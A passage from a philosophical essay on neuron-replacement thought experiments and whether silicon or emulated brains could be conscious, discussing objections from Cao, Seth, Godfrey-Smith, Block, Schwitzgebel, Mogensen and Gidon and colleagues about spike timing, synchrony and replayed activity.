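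But if a living cell responds differently to different neurons in a group, the converter must select which of them should fire, and a mean-field model doesn't contain that information. The units must also learn as the originals would have, since Chalmers requires the organization to determine what the person would do in any situation, not just during a short conversation.

A builder can try this without surgery by starting from a saved state of a spiking emulation, replacing a growing share of its neurons with rate units, and comparing what the emulation says and does. Any two runs will diverge, so the comparison needs many runs of each version. If the emulation's reports move outside the normal range, the rate units lack something that behaviour depends on. If the reports stay within that range, the builder has the kind of series that the fading argument needs, but still has to decide whether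 to accept the argument.

### How much a true replacement has to match

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) doubts that a chip could do a neuron's job at all. A neuron's activity changes how it responds later, so a replacement has to reproduce those internal changes as well as the spikes. The relevant part may be a single branch of a neuron that releases transmitter locally without affecting the cell body. Speed matters too, because many mental states depend on being properly coupled in time to other processes or to the world.

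In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) repeats one of Cao's examples. Nitric oxide, which neurons use for signalling, passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon brain would have to detect it, or a simulated version of it, in infeasibly many places. Seth adds that some spikes protect the neuron by preventing a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, and he infers that spiking can't be separated from metabolism.

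The nitric oxide example is a stronger objection to chips inside a living brain than to emulations. A diffusing gas varies smoothly from place to place, so a program might calculate its concentration on a fairly coarse grid. A replacement neuron doesn't need the protective spikes itself, but its neighbours still receive them, so the replacement has to predict when they would occur. This requires a model of the cell's chemistry, but not a living cell. Still, a unit that matches only firing rates is much further from Cao's standard than the chips she criticizes.

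Cao notes that her argument is compatible with Chalmers's principle that the same organization brings the same experience, because her doubt is whether silicon can have that organization. Seth likewise says that these objections disprove the assumption that silicon consciousness must be possible, but don't disprove silicon consciousness itself.

In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) uses timing as his main example. He thinks it makes no sense to ask how precise the timing of a "perfect" duplicate must be. If a process takes a millisecond longer or two processes are slightly less synchronous, the duplicate is a little less similar. These differences add up as more neurons are replaced, so experience may change "first a little, then a lot".

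In an earlier passage that Godfrey-Smith discusses, Chalmers replies that a duplicate only has to stay within the range of results that the brain's own noise allows. This is much like the principle used above to set a precision limit. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons change as they work, so small differences compound over time in a way that can't be seen in a single operation.

He is right about consistent errors, but random errors like the brain's own matter less, because the original brain would have drifted too. Chalmers's reply therefore applies to units whose timing varies as the brain's does, but not to units that scatter their spikes over 100 ms.

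Functionalists can also reply that a coarser organization is enough, and Chalmers's definition allows this if the coarser description still determines behaviour. For the neuron with 100 inputs, a description using only average rates doesn't do this, but one that also includes clustering might.

Another reason Godfrey-Smith cares about synchrony is that he suspects large-scale rhythms help to produce experience. He cites experiments on flies in which a brain rhythm of 20 to 30 Hz locked to the flicker of whichever object the fly was attending to. Those experiments concern attention and don't show whether a fly experiences anything.

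### From unchanged reports to unchanged experience

Experience may change during the replacement even if every report stays the same. The philosopher Ned Block argues that the fading argument begs the question. If experience depends on living tissue, it does change during the replacement, and normal behaviour doesn't show otherwise. Mogensen reports a related objection of Block's, that Joe is malfunctioning because his introspection is failing completely. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his organization is normal, but whether normal organization is enough is the point in dispute.

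Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar objection to the dancing argument. He argues that if the new circuit sends exactly the same signals to the front of the brain as the old one, it isn't absurd that introspection would miss a real change in experience. Seth makes the more general point that a person's experience can change without the person noticing.

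These objections are fair, and Chalmers grants that unnoticed changes are logically possible. But most of the human evidence linking synchrony to consciousness comes from experiments in which people reported what they saw. If reports can be completely wrong about experience whenever synchrony is missing, defenders of the constitutive claim have weaker evidence that synchrony matters.

Mogensen's own solution is to suppose that each experience is a particular brain-wide pattern of synchronized activity in living tissue. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less and less clear whether the pattern still counts as *brain* activity, just as it can be unclear whether a few grains make a heap. Halfway through the replacement, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience. He definitely has no other experience, so there is no faded one for him to misdescribe.

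If the replacements are rate units, the same reasoning could apply to the synchrony itself, since there may be no exact point at which too few synchronized neurons remain. Mogensen claims only to have weakened the argument. His answer requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen considers the assumption about brain-wide patterns the weakest part of his answer.

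### Replayed spike trains

Rate units lose spike timing but may keep neurons influencing one another. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, consider the reverse, in a thought experiment based on Zuboff's story of the divided brain. Scientists record every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. They then proceed as follows:

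1. **Replay.** Electrodes force every neuron to repeat its recorded spikes, overriding all other input. She presses the button again.
2. **Disconnect.** The scientists block every synapse while the replay continues. The spikes are the same as before, and she presses the button.
3. **Scatter.** They cut out the visual cortex, and eventually separate all the neurons, each still firing on schedule.

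Every spike still occurs at the same time, so synchrony, phase and neural complexity are unchanged. If the right spike timing were sufficient for consciousness, neurons scattered across a continent could together see green. Gidon and colleagues think that several theories, including Crick and Koch's, do not rule this out. Supporters of integrated information theory would say that she loses consciousness at the first step, when the neurons stop affecting one another. On a field theory, she might remain conscious until the scientists move the tissue.

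The scattered brain is a good reason to doubt that timing alone is enough, though it doesn't show that timing is unnecessary.

In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) takes the opposite view, conjecturing that conscious states depend on which activity occurs, not on what causes it. He points out that electrical stimulation during brain surgery can make awake patients feel emotions and see images. But the stimulated neurons still affect the rest of an intact brain in the usual way, so this doesn't test a complete replay. Visual prostheses might come closer to such a test. Gidon and colleagues suggest that if causal links between neurons matter, stimulating more and more of the visual cortex could at some point make vision worse.

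In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2025), the same team later simulated a version that is awkward for functionalists. It had five neurons that all fired in response to green light but not to red. The team recorded the response to green, then attached a device that monitored each neuron's voltage and injected current only if the voltage departed from the recording. When they showed green again, the device did nothing, and the neurons caused one another's spikes as usual. If they had shown red instead, the device would have made the neurons fire as they had for green.

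An idle device has therefore changed what the network would do in other circumstances without changing its actual activity. Chalmers's definition of functional organization includes those unrealized possibilities, so the device seems able to remove consciousness without ever acting. Functionalists can reply that a device that never acts isn't part of the system. Gidon and colleagues answer that it is, because it determines which states the network can reach. Supporters of integrated information theory accept the odd result because they think consciousness depends on what a system could do as well as on what it is doing.
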